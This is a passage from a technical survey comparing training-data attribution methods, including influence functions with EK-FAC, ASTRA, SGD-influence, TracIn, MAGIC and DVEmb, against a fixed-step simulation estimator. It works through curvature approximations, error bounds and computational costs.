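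The first simplification treats each layer separately and sets the curvature between layers to zero. This isn't enough by itself, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries.

The second uses the structure of a layer's gradient. For one input, this gradient is the outer product of the layer's input vector a and the gradient δ at its output. The layer's block is the average of aa⊤ ⊗ δδ⊤, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. K-FAC, the older method, assumes that a and δ are independent and replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages, A ⊗ S. Each factor has only a million entries. The Kronecker products of their eigenvectors are the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, and the products of their eigenvalues are its eigenvalues.

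Those products can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight, and a and δ are both 2 on half the inputs and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature, the average of a²δ², is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ², which are both 2, and gets 4. If δ is instead 2 on the inputs where a is 0, and 0 on the rest, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each one as the average squared component of the gradient, using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. It gets both one-weight cases right. To solve the system, it expresses g in these eigenvectors, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

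EK-FAC has no truncation error, even in flat directions. Its errors arise because it omits the curvature between layers and its eigenvectors don't match the true ones. Running it for longer doesn't reduce these errors, whereas truncation error shrinks with more steps.

Grosse and colleagues made EK-FAC the standard choice for language models. They applied it to models with up to 50 billion parameters, though only to the feed-forward layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* cites their finding that EK-FAC is often more accurate than LiSSA for the same amount of computation. It also notes that LiSSA has done poorly in some public comparisons, occasionally worse than plain gradient dot products. Since LiSSA would converge to the exact answer for its chosen λ, those results are probably due to poor settings or too few steps.

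### ASTRA combines the two

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* also introduces ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA. Let P be EK-FAC's version of the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, and let G̃_t be the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a random batch. The update is

u_{t+1} = u_t − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G̃_t + λI)u_t − g]

ASTRA differs from LiSSA only in the preconditioner, (P + λI)⁻¹. With α = 1, the first step from zero gives exactly EK-FAC's answer, so ASTRA starts there and uses later steps to correct it. On average, the bracketed term is zero only when (G + λI)u = g, whatever P is, so errors in EK-FAC affect how fast ASTRA converges but not the answer it converges to.

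Preconditioning with P shortens the unroll. If P and G had the same eigenvectors, each step would multiply the error along an eigenvector by 1 − α(σ + λ)/(p + λ), where σ is G's curvature along it and p is P's. If EK-FAC also got every damped curvature right to within a factor of two, (σ + λ)/(p + λ) would lie between 0.5 and 2. The condition number would then be at most 4, and reaching a 1% error would take about ten steps with the best α, compared with 2,305 in the earlier example without the preconditioner. It takes more steps in practice because the eigenvectors don't match exactly.

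The researchers ran ASTRA for 200 steps on small networks and 300 on GPT-2. They also tuned the step size for both methods on four datasets. The best value for ASTRA was 0.01 on all four, while the best value for plain LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA's LDS usually levelled off within 200 steps, and LiSSA's rose more slowly.

ASTRA achieved a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting when both used the same damping. Averaging scores over several trained models often raised the LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC influence functions reached only 0.25. EK-FAC needs further assumptions for convolutions about how gradients vary across an image, which left more error for ASTRA to correct.

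The printed settings don't make clear how far these runs converged. For the digit network, the step sizes add up to only about 0.5 over 200 steps, even with momentum. In a direction where EK-FAC's damped curvature is twice the true value, those steps would remove only about a fifth of EK-FAC's error. Either the runs stopped before converging or the settings are incomplete.

### Could the simulation use the same preconditioner?

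The derivation also allows steps preconditioned with EK-FAC's matrix (P + λI)⁻¹. At each step, both runs would multiply the gradient of their altered loss by this matrix before updating. The response then follows the formula already given for Adam's fixed scaling, with (P + λI)⁻¹ as the scaling matrix. One step with η = 1 gives EK-FAC's response to g_b, and more steps move it towards the damped influence score. If P were exact, every direction would be missing the same fraction of its response after T steps, (1 − η)^T. Stopping early would then shrink all the scores by the same factor and preserve their ranking, whereas stopping plain gradient steps early underestimates the response in flat directions.

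However, a preconditioner makes negative curvature much more dangerous. Suppose a direction has true curvature −0.05, EK-FAC estimates it as 0, and λ = 0.01. Each plain step at η = 0.03 multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1.0012, which is harmless over 200 steps, while each preconditioned step at η = 1 multiplies it by 5. With preconditioning, any leftover gradient at θ* also pushes the parameters much further in flat directions. If the loss is convex in the outputs, simulating the proximal Bregman objective avoids both problems at the start of the run.

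The other objection is that EK-FAC needs special code for every type of layer, so the simulation would no longer run on ordinary training code. Someone who already has EK-FAC could instead run ASTRA on g_b and store the result for the usual readout. Preconditioned simulation makes more sense with a simpler preconditioner, such as the scaling that Adam saved during training. Nobody appears to have tested either version for attribution.

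### Does more accurate curvature give better attribution?

In the small digit networks that Hong and colleagues studied, more accurate versions of the Hessian gave better influence estimates. They simplified the Hessian one step at a time and retrained about 5,000 models per setting to measure the LDS. The exact Hessian was consistently at least as good as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, followed by the version without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

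The table gives each simplification's share of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's factored eigenvectors | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

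K-FAC's eigenvalues were usually the largest source of curvature error, but across all the settings they caused only 18% to 46% of the drop in LDS. According to the paper's abstract, however, they account for most of the lost attribution quality.

The simplification in the first row, using the Gauss-Newton Hessian, matters for the simulation. It removes negative curvature, but it was also the most damaging simplification for a barely trained network. It did little harm after 1,000 epochs. Ordinary simulated steps use the loss itself, so they avoid all four simplifications but still have truncation error.

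Hong and colleagues measured curvature error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and comparing the result with the original gradient. For S_T, with H_λ as the true matrix, the difference is exactly −(I − ηH_λ)^T g. This is easy to compute, but it understates how much truncation affects the score. In the earlier example, where 99% of the squared gradient is in a steep direction, the measured error after 200 steps is 0.3%, but the score is missing a quarter of its value. A low error on this test is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has run for long enough.

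### What people use on language models now

Using curvature seems to help on language models, even with heavy damping. Klochkov and Liu took ten facts, each worded in two ways, and compared all 20 sentences on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, using both normalised gradient dot products and normalised influence scores at λ = 5. Unrelated sentences had higher similarity under the dot products, so the influence scores more clearly separated rewordings of the same fact from unrelated sentences. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the directions of highest curvature hold features common to all text, such as sentence structure, and that the inverse Hessian suppresses these features.

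A short simulation could do much of this. At η = 0.001, 200 steps have an implied damping of 5, well below the curvatures of that model's steepest directions, which are in the hundreds. But the test used only 20 sentences, so its result is suggestive at most.

The large recent systems avoid iterative solvers. *LoRIF* compresses every training gradient with random projections, builds a Gauss-Newton matrix from the compressed gradients, and keeps only the r directions with the highest curvature. It treats the curvature in every other direction as zero, so with damping λ, the inverse scales all of those directions by 1/λ. On GPT-2 small, LoRIF's LDS approached that of the full matrix even when r was far below the number of compressed dimensions. The researchers also ran it on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

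This result is encouraging for truncated simulation, which has a similar pattern of responses. It is also compatible with the drop in LDS that ASTRA reports after removing flat directions altogether, since neither LoRIF nor the simulation removes them. The size of the uniform response still matters, and LoRIF's result applies to compressed gradients, which may already have lost some detail in the flat directions.

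*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses EK-FAC both to weight the gradients and to choose which directions to keep. The method then refines those directions using the training gradients and stores only the sign of each number in the projected gradient, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, it predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods tested, with a sixteenth of the storage. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it stored less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that stored over 100 times as much.

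For the OLMo models, Heo and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the compressed scores matched uncompressed EK-FAC scores, not by retraining. The reference scores therefore include any modelling error in EK-FAC.

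## How does it compare with methods that differentiate back through training?

The inverse-Hessian solvers and the fixed-step simulation both start at the trained parameters θ*. Other methods work out how example b affected each update from the beginning of training to θ*. Hammoudeh and Lowd call these dynamic estimators, and call estimators that use only the final parameters static. The simulation needs only θ*, like a static estimator, but its algebra is a special case of the algebra used by dynamic estimators.

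### Forward and reverse accumulation

Take a training run of three gradient-descent steps, from θ_0 to θ_3, and give b's loss an extra weight x = ε/N at every step. Let z_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to x. Differentiating the update gives

z_{t+1} = J_t z_t − η g_t, where J_t = I − ηH_t

Here H_t is the Hessian at θ_t and g_t is b's gradient there. The matrix J_t is the step's Jacobian, which turns a small displacement before the step into the displacement after it. The starting point doesn't depend on x, so z_0 = 0 and

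z_3 = −η (J_2 J_1 g_0 + J_2 g_1 + g_2)

The score is g_q⊤z_3, with the query gradient g_q taken at θ_3. There are two ways to compute it.

Forward accumulation runs in the same order as training. In a one-parameter model with η = 0.1, suppose the curvature is 2 at θ_1 and 1 at θ_2, so J_1 = 0.8 and J_2 = 0.9, and b's gradients are 3, 2 and 1. Then z_1 = −0.3, z_2 = 0.8 × (−0.3) − 0.2 = −0.44, and z_3 = 0.9 × (−0.44) − 0.1 = −0.496. The computation can discard each θ_t after using it, and z_3 can be reused for every later query, but the method must compute a separate z for each training example.

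Reverse accumulation starts from the query, with u = g_q = 1 at the end of the run. Multiplying u by J_2 gives 0.9, and multiplying that by J_1 gives 0.72. Multiplying each value of u by −η and by b's gradient at the matching step gives −0.1, −0.18 and −0.216, which again add up to −0.496. The same three values of u give the score of every other training example, but each new query needs a new pass. The pass also needs θ_2, θ_1 and θ_0 in that order, so the method has to store or recompute them.

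For a run of K steps, N training examples and Q queries, the two compare as follows.

| | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| One pass covers | One example, every query | One query, every example |
| Hessian-vector products | NK | QK |
| Extra memory | One vector per example traced | Parameters at all K steps |

A vector the size of the 120-million-parameter GPT-2 takes up 0.48 gigabytes. Tracing a million examples forward at once would need 480 terabytes, while storing a 10,000-step run for the reverse pass would need 4.8 terabytes. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) lists the option of reducing the reverse pass's memory use by saving the parameters only every √K steps of a K-step run and rerunning the segments in between. This roughly doubles the computation and cuts the memory for the 10,000-step run to around 100 gigabytes.

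Ma and Nyarko's simulation is forward accumulation by finite differences, started at θ*.

### SGD-influence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) applied the reverse pass to attribution in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They define b's SGD-influence as the difference between the parameters of the actual run and those of a run with the same starting point and the same batches with b removed.

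Suppose b appears once, in a batch of size B at step s. Leaving it out removes its push, so the next parameters differ by (η_s/B) g_s. Both runs use identical batches from then on, and to first order each step multiplies the difference by J_t = I − η_tH_t, where H_t is now the Hessian of that step's batch. The final difference is

J_{K−1} ⋯ J_{s+1} (η_s/B) g_s

If b appears in several epochs, the estimate adds one such term for each appearance. To compute it, Hara and colleagues save the batch indices, learning rate and parameters at every step, then retrace the run backwards from the query gradient.

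This estimate reduces to the response operator when nothing changes during the run. Let the Hessian and b's gradient stay fixed, and give b the same weight, 1/N, at every step, as in full-batch training. The terms then add up to

(1/N) η Σ (I − ηH)^t g_b = (1/N) S_K g_b for t from 0 to K − 1

which is the simulation's response to removing b, with K steps in place of T and no damping.

The equal weights matter in steep directions. Suppose each epoch has ten batches, b is always in the same position, and ηh = 0.1. After many epochs, the response is 1.54/h if b is in the last batch and 0.59/h if it is in the first. The average over all ten positions is exactly 1/h. In flat directions the position hardly matters, because ten steps shrink a displacement very little.

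An appendix to the paper tries another way of relating SGD-influence to the inverse Hessian, but the argument fails. It solves for H⁻¹g_b by gradient descent starting from g_b, which after T steps gives (I − ηH)^T g_b + S_T g_b, where S_T is a sum of T terms. Hara and colleagues keep the first part, which resembles their own product of Jacobians, and drop the second because each of its terms is small. But the sum of those terms is what converges to H⁻¹g_b. With h = 0.5, η = 0.1 and g_b = 1, the first part is 0.006 after 100 steps and the second is 1.988.

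Their experiments don't depend on that argument. They trained on random sets of 200 examples, reran training without each one in turn, and compared the estimated and actual effects on the validation loss using Kendall's τ. For logistic regression on two digits, SGD-influence scored 0.95 and Koh and Liang's formula 0.70. For a network with two layers of eight units, the scores were 0.45 and 0.27. Part of the gap arises because the reruns kept the original batches, and the inverse Hessian can't account for batch order. Koh and Liang's formula also used a damping of 1 for the network.

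### Retracing only the last epoch

Storing every step takes a lot of space for larger models, so Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last of 20 epochs. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removed the training examples they estimated to be most harmful, and retrained. Over 30 random splits of the data, this lowered the test error significantly when they removed between 10 and 1,000 MNIST digits, or between 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 images. Retracing only the last epoch did about as well as retracing all 20.

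Differentiating back through only the last epoch is a truncation, because it treats the parameters at the start of that epoch as fixed. For MNIST, one epoch is 781 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, which gives a training time (steps times learning rate) of 39. If the Hessian and gradient are fixed, the response averaged over b's possible positions in the epoch is (1/N) S_781 g_b. In directions with curvature well below 1/39, or 0.026, the truncation therefore removes most of the response retained from earlier epochs.

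The main test couldn't reveal much of that loss. When Hara and colleagues retrained, they ran 19 ordinary epochs with all the data and left out the chosen examples only in the last one. The actual effect was truncated in the same way as the estimate. (They report the results of leaving the examples out throughout in an appendix.)

A follow-up, *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021), uses an approximation that stores less data so that SGD-influence can run inside Neural Network Console, an automated machine-learning tool.

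### HyDRA drops the Hessian

*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses forward accumulation and sets the Hessian of the data loss to zero, so only weight decay still shrinks old displacements. Each training example's response is then a running sum of its own gradients, with no Hessian-vector products. In one experiment, this cut the running time by a factor of 971.

In the three-step example, HyDRA gives −0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = −0.6 instead of −0.496. The error is modest because curvature has little effect over three steps, but it can be much larger over a long run. In a direction with curvature 1 and a constant gradient, the true response after a training time of 576 is 1, while HyDRA's is 576 if weight decay is negligible. HyDRA's response is accurate in flat directions but far too large in steep ones, where a truncated response is accurate.

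Chen and colleagues prove two bounds on this error. With a constant learning rate, the first is an upper bound of M times L/w, where M bounds the size of the true response, L is the largest curvature and w is the weight-decay coefficient. With L = 10 and w = 0.0005, this bound is 20,000 times M, so it allows errors far larger than the true response.

According to the second theorem, the error vanishes in a long run if the learning rate decays exponentially, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 1% per step, so that the learning rates add up to never more than 10, however long the run lasts. With curvature 1, a constant gradient of 1 and w = 0.001, the true response settles at about 1 and HyDRA's at about 10. Both stop changing as the learning rate goes to zero, so the gap remains.

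The paper also reports that HyDRA's scores correlated highly with scores computed with the Hessian, more so than influence-function scores did. But in the FashionMNIST test by Bae and colleagues, HyDRA had the lowest LDS of the methods compared.

### TracIn adds up gradient products

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), instead defines b's ideal score as the total reduction in q's loss over all the steps that use b. If each step uses one example, the scores of the whole training set add up exactly to the fall in q's loss over training.

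To first order, one step on b reduces q's loss by η times the dot product of their gradients at that step. TracIn sums these products, and its practical version computes them only at saved checkpoints. The first-order approximation was accurate on MNIST, where the estimated and actual loss changes for single steps had a correlation of 0.978.

TracIn leaves out every J_t in the exact derivative and takes the query gradient at each step instead of at the end. Suppose the query gradient in the three-step example is 2, 1.5 and 1.2 at the start of the three steps and 1 at the end of training. With the sign used here, TracIn gives −0.1 × (2 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 + 1.2 × 1) = −1.02, about twice the exact derivative. TracIn counts all of the loss reduction that b caused early on, although some of it would have happened anyway because later steps would have moved the parameters the same way.

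Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the pair mattered. TracIn credits both copies, so it is a reasonable way to divide the loss reduction among the data, but a poor predictor of what happens when one copy is deleted.

The TracIn paper's main evidence comes from a test of finding wrong labels. In the test, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were mislabelled, and all the images were ranked by each one's influence on its own loss. TracIn found over 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions found less than half. This test uses the same example as b and q, so each product is a squared gradient length, and the results provide little evidence about scores between different examples.

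### Truncated back-propagation

HyDRA and TracIn reduce the computation for each step. Shaban and colleagues instead keep the exact Jacobians but differentiate back through only the last m steps of the run. They study this for hyperparameters, and their result also applies to attribution if we treat b's weight as a hyperparameter.

Assume that every direction has curvature of at least α > 0 along the whole run, and that η is at most one over the largest curvature. The error from ignoring the earlier steps is then at most

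(1 − ηα)^m ‖g_q‖ ‖g_b‖ / α

where ‖g_b‖ is the largest gradient b had during the ignored steps. The bound falls exponentially with the number of steps kept. It is also the worst case of the truncation error derived earlier, with m in place of T and α in place of h.

Flat directions weaken the bound because a small α both slows the exponential decay and appears in the denominator. With α = 0.01, η = 0.03 and m = 200, the bound is 94‖g_q‖‖g_b‖, nearly as large as the full score's upper limit of 100‖g_q‖‖g_b‖. If any direction is completely flat, there is no bound.

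A neural network's training loss is at best strongly convex near the end of the run. For this case, Shaban and colleagues give a weaker bound, which replaces 1/(ηα) in the general formula with 2^(K−m+1) because a step through strongly negative curvature can double a displacement. Each step left out of the reverse pass therefore doubles the bound, and with the same α and η, halving it again takes 2,310 more kept steps. This bound is useful only when the reverse pass covers nearly the whole run.

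Truncation worked well in their own experiments, where tuning hyperparameters by back-propagating through only a few steps often matched tuning with the full derivative and took half the time. But tuning only needs a direction that lowers the objective, and they prove that, under some further conditions, back-propagating through even one step provides one. Attribution compares scores with each other, so it also needs their relative sizes to be right.

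If the run has converged, truncated back-propagation gives the same truncated Neumann series as the simulation. Shaban and colleagues prefer conjugate gradient in that case. If the run hasn't converged, they prefer truncated back-propagation, because the implicit formula then has an error that remains even when its linear system is solved exactly.

### MAGIC computes the whole derivative

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom backpropagate exactly through every step of training. They fix the random starting point and the batch order, so the final model depends only on the weights on the training examples. To handle Adam, they include its running averages in the state along with the parameters, as AdamW-influence does.

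The REPLAY algorithm keeps memory use manageable by saving a small number of states and rerunning parts of training to recover the others when the reverse pass needs them. Memory grows with log K rather than K, and computation grows with K log K. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further query takes the same amount again.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's scores by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with everything else fixed. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for instruction tuning of the language model Gemma-2B, where TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss changes, which the other two methods got wrong by orders of magnitude.

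These figures aren't comparable with the 0.49 that Ma and Nyarko report for a different network, because fixing the randomness removes the noise between runs. The gap with TRAK and EK-FAC also partly reflects different targets, because those methods estimate how a typical run would respond. Still, an LDS of 0.96 shows that an exactly computed first-order derivative can predict the effect of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly. The LDS fell as the share removed rose to 20%, where the effect of the weights is no longer linear.

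The method needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This leaves out the influence of data during those early steps, while Hara and colleagues' last-epoch version covers only the final epoch.

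### When does the exact derivative predict retraining?

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic, and tested MAGIC on them. The training problems required multiplication and then addition, and the test problems reversed that order.

Differentiating through the full run of an 86-million-parameter model failed. The vector that the reverse pass carries grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. At that rate, a number of ordinary size exceeds the single-precision limit after 18,000 to 22,000 steps, so the reverse pass would overflow before it got back to roughly the first third of training. Negative curvature has a similar effect on a long simulation.

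Clipping the vector kept the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance. Each LDS was computed from only 12 retrained subsets, so a moderate correlation isn't ruled out. Clipped scores are also no longer the exact derivative. More precise arithmetic would avoid the overflow, but a linear prediction from a derivative that large would be wrong for any removal large enough to matter.

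Results were very different over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed the loss only to the text in those steps. In four such windows, the median LDS was at least 0.86, and in three of them it was at least 0.99. Gradient dot products at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retrained models. For the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when the window was extended to 400 steps, but the batches were also smaller, so the length may not be the only cause.

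These windows are the closest published test of a short unrolled run on a language model, and they support using such a run to predict the effect of limited further training. They are less informative about the fixed-step estimator because they used the model's real batches and optimiser, with each block of text appearing at its own step, whereas Ma and Nyarko take plain gradient steps and apply b's extra weight at every one. It is also unclear how much of the advantage over gradient dot products came from accounting for curvature and how much from accounting for the optimiser.

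### DVEmb stores one vector per training example

MAGIC needs a new pass for each query. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, avoid this by storing a vector for each training example, as Ma and Nyarko do. Their "data value embedding", or DVEmb, for an example used at step s is

e_s(b) = η_s J_{K−1} ⋯ J_{s+1} g_s

Its dot product with the query gradient estimates how much q's loss would rise if b were missing from that step. This is SGD-influence without the division by batch size, because Wang and colleagues sum the losses in a batch instead of averaging them.

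Computing the product separately for every example would take far too long. They replace each batch Hessian with the sum of g_a g_a⊤ over the batch's examples a, where g_a is that example's gradient at the time, a common stand-in for the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Multiplying out the Jacobians then gives

e_s(b) = η_s g_s − η_s Σ (g_a⊤ g_s) e_t(a)

where the sum covers every example a used at every later step t. The algorithm starts at the last step, where the sum is empty, and works backwards. It keeps a running matrix built from the later examples, so it never has to revisit them one by one.

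The formula shows how later data can make an example redundant. If b has gradient 1 and η = 0.1, b's vector is 0.1 with no later data. One later example with the same gradient reduces it to 0.09, and ten such examples, one per step, reduce it to 0.035.

To save space, Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and treat each layer separately. For a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the vectors took up 171 gigabytes. To check the scores, they retrained a small MNIST network, leaving out one example at a time and keeping the batch order the same. The scores correlated strongly with the actual changes, while influence functions correlated only weakly.

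In Wang and colleagues' theory, the first-order error stays below a constant, however long the run, if the learning rate falls like 1/√t and never exceeds a multiple of 1/√K. The learning-rate condition alone doesn't guarantee a bounded error. A constant rate of γ/√K meets the condition, but Hara and colleagues' bound for non-convex losses grows exponentially with √K at that rate. Persistent negative curvature can cause such growth. With γ = 1, a direction of curvature −0.05 multiplies an early displacement by about 150 over 10,000 steps and by about 5 × 10²¹ over a million. Wang and colleagues say that their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, which must exclude this kind of growth. Their bound also doesn't cover the error from compressing the gradients or replacing the Hessian.

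DVEmb assumes plain SGD, even for models trained with Adam. The comparisons of SGD-influence and AdamW-influence suggest that this assumption can make its estimates much less accurate.

### A part in the run or a response at the end

An exact derivative through training estimates how b affected the run that produced the model, while the simulation estimates how the finished model would respond to more or less of b, so the two can differ even when both are computed without error.

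Suppose a 10,000-step run with η = 0.1 uses the same text twice, at steps 100 and 9,900, and its gradient is the same both times. In a direction with curvature 0.01, about 90% of the displacement from the second use remains at the end, but only 0.005% of the displacement from the first, so SGD-influence gives the two uses very different scores. The simulation uses only the text's gradient at θ*, so it gives both uses the same score. It can also score a text that was never in the training set, which SGD-influence can't do because it measures the effect of removing a text from the run.

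Early training data can have a lasting influence. In the Pythia run, Wang and colleagues found that the average influence of a batch was very high at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. To test this, they selected better training data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, which worked nearly as well as selecting it throughout. A simulation that starts from θ* can miss this early influence.

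Scores from differentiating back through a real training run also depend on the details of that run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the original ones (−0.01 to 0.09), even though each ranking predicted retraining within its own run. Only patterns across whole kinds of data, such as worked examples, carried over. Such a ranking can help explain one model, but it is a poor guide to which individual texts to buy for the next one. Averaging over many runs would give a more general answer but take many times the compute. We don't know whether the simulation's scores carry over any better between runs, because Ma and Nyarko didn't test it.

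## What does the simulation cost, and when does that cost pay off?

The simulation takes more computation as the number of training examples grows, and the readout takes more as the number of example–query pairs grows. Ma and Nyarko analyse both theoretically but don't report any running times.

### The simulated steps

For |B| examples, the simulation takes on the order of |B|T backpropagations. Ma and Nyarko describe this total as independent of the size of the training set, which is true only if every step uses a batch of fixed size. Their update, as written, uses the gradient of the mean loss over all N examples, so each step requires N example gradients. With this update and T = 200, the two runs for one example take 400 passes through the data. Retraining without the example takes 20 passes for a network that trains for 20 epochs, and about one for a language model that sees each text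 once.

The table gives the number of example gradients needed to attribute one example at T = 200. The batch column includes b's own gradient at each step.

| Training set | Full batches | Batches of 64 | Retraining for 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 million | 26,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 400 million | 26,000 | 20 million |

With full batches, the simulation takes 20 times as much work as retraining. With batches of 64, it takes about a quarter as much on the small training set and about a thousandth as much on the large one. The comparison slightly favors retraining, because a single retrained model provides almost no information about the effect of one example.

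Suppose a language model trains on 20 billion tokens, and each simulated step uses half a million. A 400-step simulation processes 200 million tokens, or 1% of the training run. Running one simulation for each of 100 publishers takes as much computation as training the model once, and running one for each of a million documents takes as much as training it 10,000 times. The mirrored variant needs half as much computation.

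### The readout

Each source-query pair takes two forward passes, so a query takes 2|B| passes for |B| sources. Ma and Nyarko describe this as comparable to an ordinary prediction, which is fair for one source, but 100 sources take 200 forward passes per query.

They also argue that even one backpropagation per query would be prohibitive for a large generative model. But one backpropagation gives the query gradient g_q, whose dot products with the stored displacements give the scores for every source. A gradient usually takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and the gap in running time can be wider. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that gradients took up to 10.92 times as long as inference on an image transformer, and 5.36 times as much memory. The forward-only readout therefore takes less arithmetic only for a single source,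 though at 10.92 times the running time it would be faster for up to five.

For text, the dot products add little computation, because a forward pass uses each parameter once per token and a dot product uses it only once. For a 500-token query and 100 sources, the gradient readout takes about as much arithmetic as 3.2 forward passes, instead of 200. For the small digit network, it reduces the arithmetic by only about half, because an image passes through each weight once. Forward passes still need less memory and no backpropagation code on the machines that serve the model.

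### Storing the displacements

At 32 bits per number, one displacement takes up 0.44 megabytes for the network with 0.11 million parameters and 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion. For the larger model, storing one displacement per source takes 400 gigabytes for 100 sources and 4 petabytes for a million examples. Storing both displacements doubles these totals.

Two runs per example still require storing only one vector, half the difference between their displacements, (d⁺ − d⁻)/2. The query is then evaluated at θ* plus and minus this vector. The second-order parts of the displacements cancel in the difference, so the error from the size of ε stays of order (ε/N)².

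Simulated displacements are harder to compress than gradients. A linear layer's gradient on a text is a sum of outer products, one per token, so Liu and colleagues store only the vectors that form those products. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the storage for a 512-token text from 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million, with no loss. A simulated displacement has this form after the first step but loses it in later steps, which multiply it by H and so mix in contributions from the rest of the training data.

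Random projection doesn't depend on that structure. In their speed tests, Liu and colleagues project each layer's gradient down to 64 × 64 numbers where the software allows it. One could project a displacement the same way, but couldn't add the projected result to the model's parameters. The readout would then need a projected query gradient, so it would no longer be forward-only.

### Simulating the query instead

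Because S_T is symmetric, g_q⊤(S_T g_b) = (S_T g_q)⊤g_b, so one can put the extra weight on the query instead, adding ±(ε/N) F(q; θ) to the training loss and comparing b's loss at the two endpoints. The readout still takes two forward passes per pair, so only the number of simulations differs. Simulating examples takes |B| simulations, and simulating queries takes |Q|, the number of queries. If examples and queries are about the same length, simulating queries takes less compute when |Q| < |B|.

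We can compare the simulation with the readout by counting a gradient as three forward passes. One simulation with T = 200 and batches of 64 then takes as much compute as 78,000 forward passes.

| Workload | Simulating examples | Simulating queries | Readout, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 1 million queries | 7.8 million | 78 billion | 200 million |
| 1 million examples, 1 query | 78 billion | 78,000 | 2 million |

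In the first row, after 39,000 queries, the readout has used more computation than the simulation of examples. In the second, simulating the query is clearly better, but the readout for each query still takes two forward passes over the whole training set, or about two-thirds of the computation in one epoch of training.

### The mirrored influence hypothesis

Ko and colleagues propose that this symmetry holds well beyond the linear theory. They hypothesize that the effect of training data on a test loss correlates with the effect that adding the test data to training has on the training data's loss.

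They tested it by retraining. For logistic regression on three image datasets, they removed single training examples and added single test examples, and the two effects had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.967. For a convolutional network, the effects of single examples were too noisy, so they compared 30 groups of training data and found correlations between 0.855 and 0.975. The second test is easier to pass than those correlations suggest. The share of wrong labels rose from 0% in the first group to 100% in the last, so almost any score that reacts to wrong labels would put the groups in roughly the right order.

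Their algorithm, Forward-INF, takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the test loss and measures how much each training example's loss changes. Unlike the simulation, it leaves the training loss out of the steps. If H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss, the displacement follows

d_{t+1} = (I + ηH_q) d_t + ηg_q

Gradient ascent on the query's loss doesn't use the training Hessian H. A few small steps give a displacement that is roughly a multiple of g_q, so the score is close to a gradient dot product. Longer runs amplify the displacement along directions where the query's loss has positive curvature. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.5 for both losses, 20 steps of ascent give a response of 3.31, compared with 1.28 for the simulation.

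Ko and colleagues justify dropping the training loss by treating it as constant near θ*, and conclude that the new minimum lies along g_q. This step is wrong because, for a displacement v, it keeps the term εg_q⊤v but drops ½v⊤Hv. Since v is proportional to ε, both terms are of order ε². Keeping both gives a minimum along H⁻¹g_q, as in the influence function.

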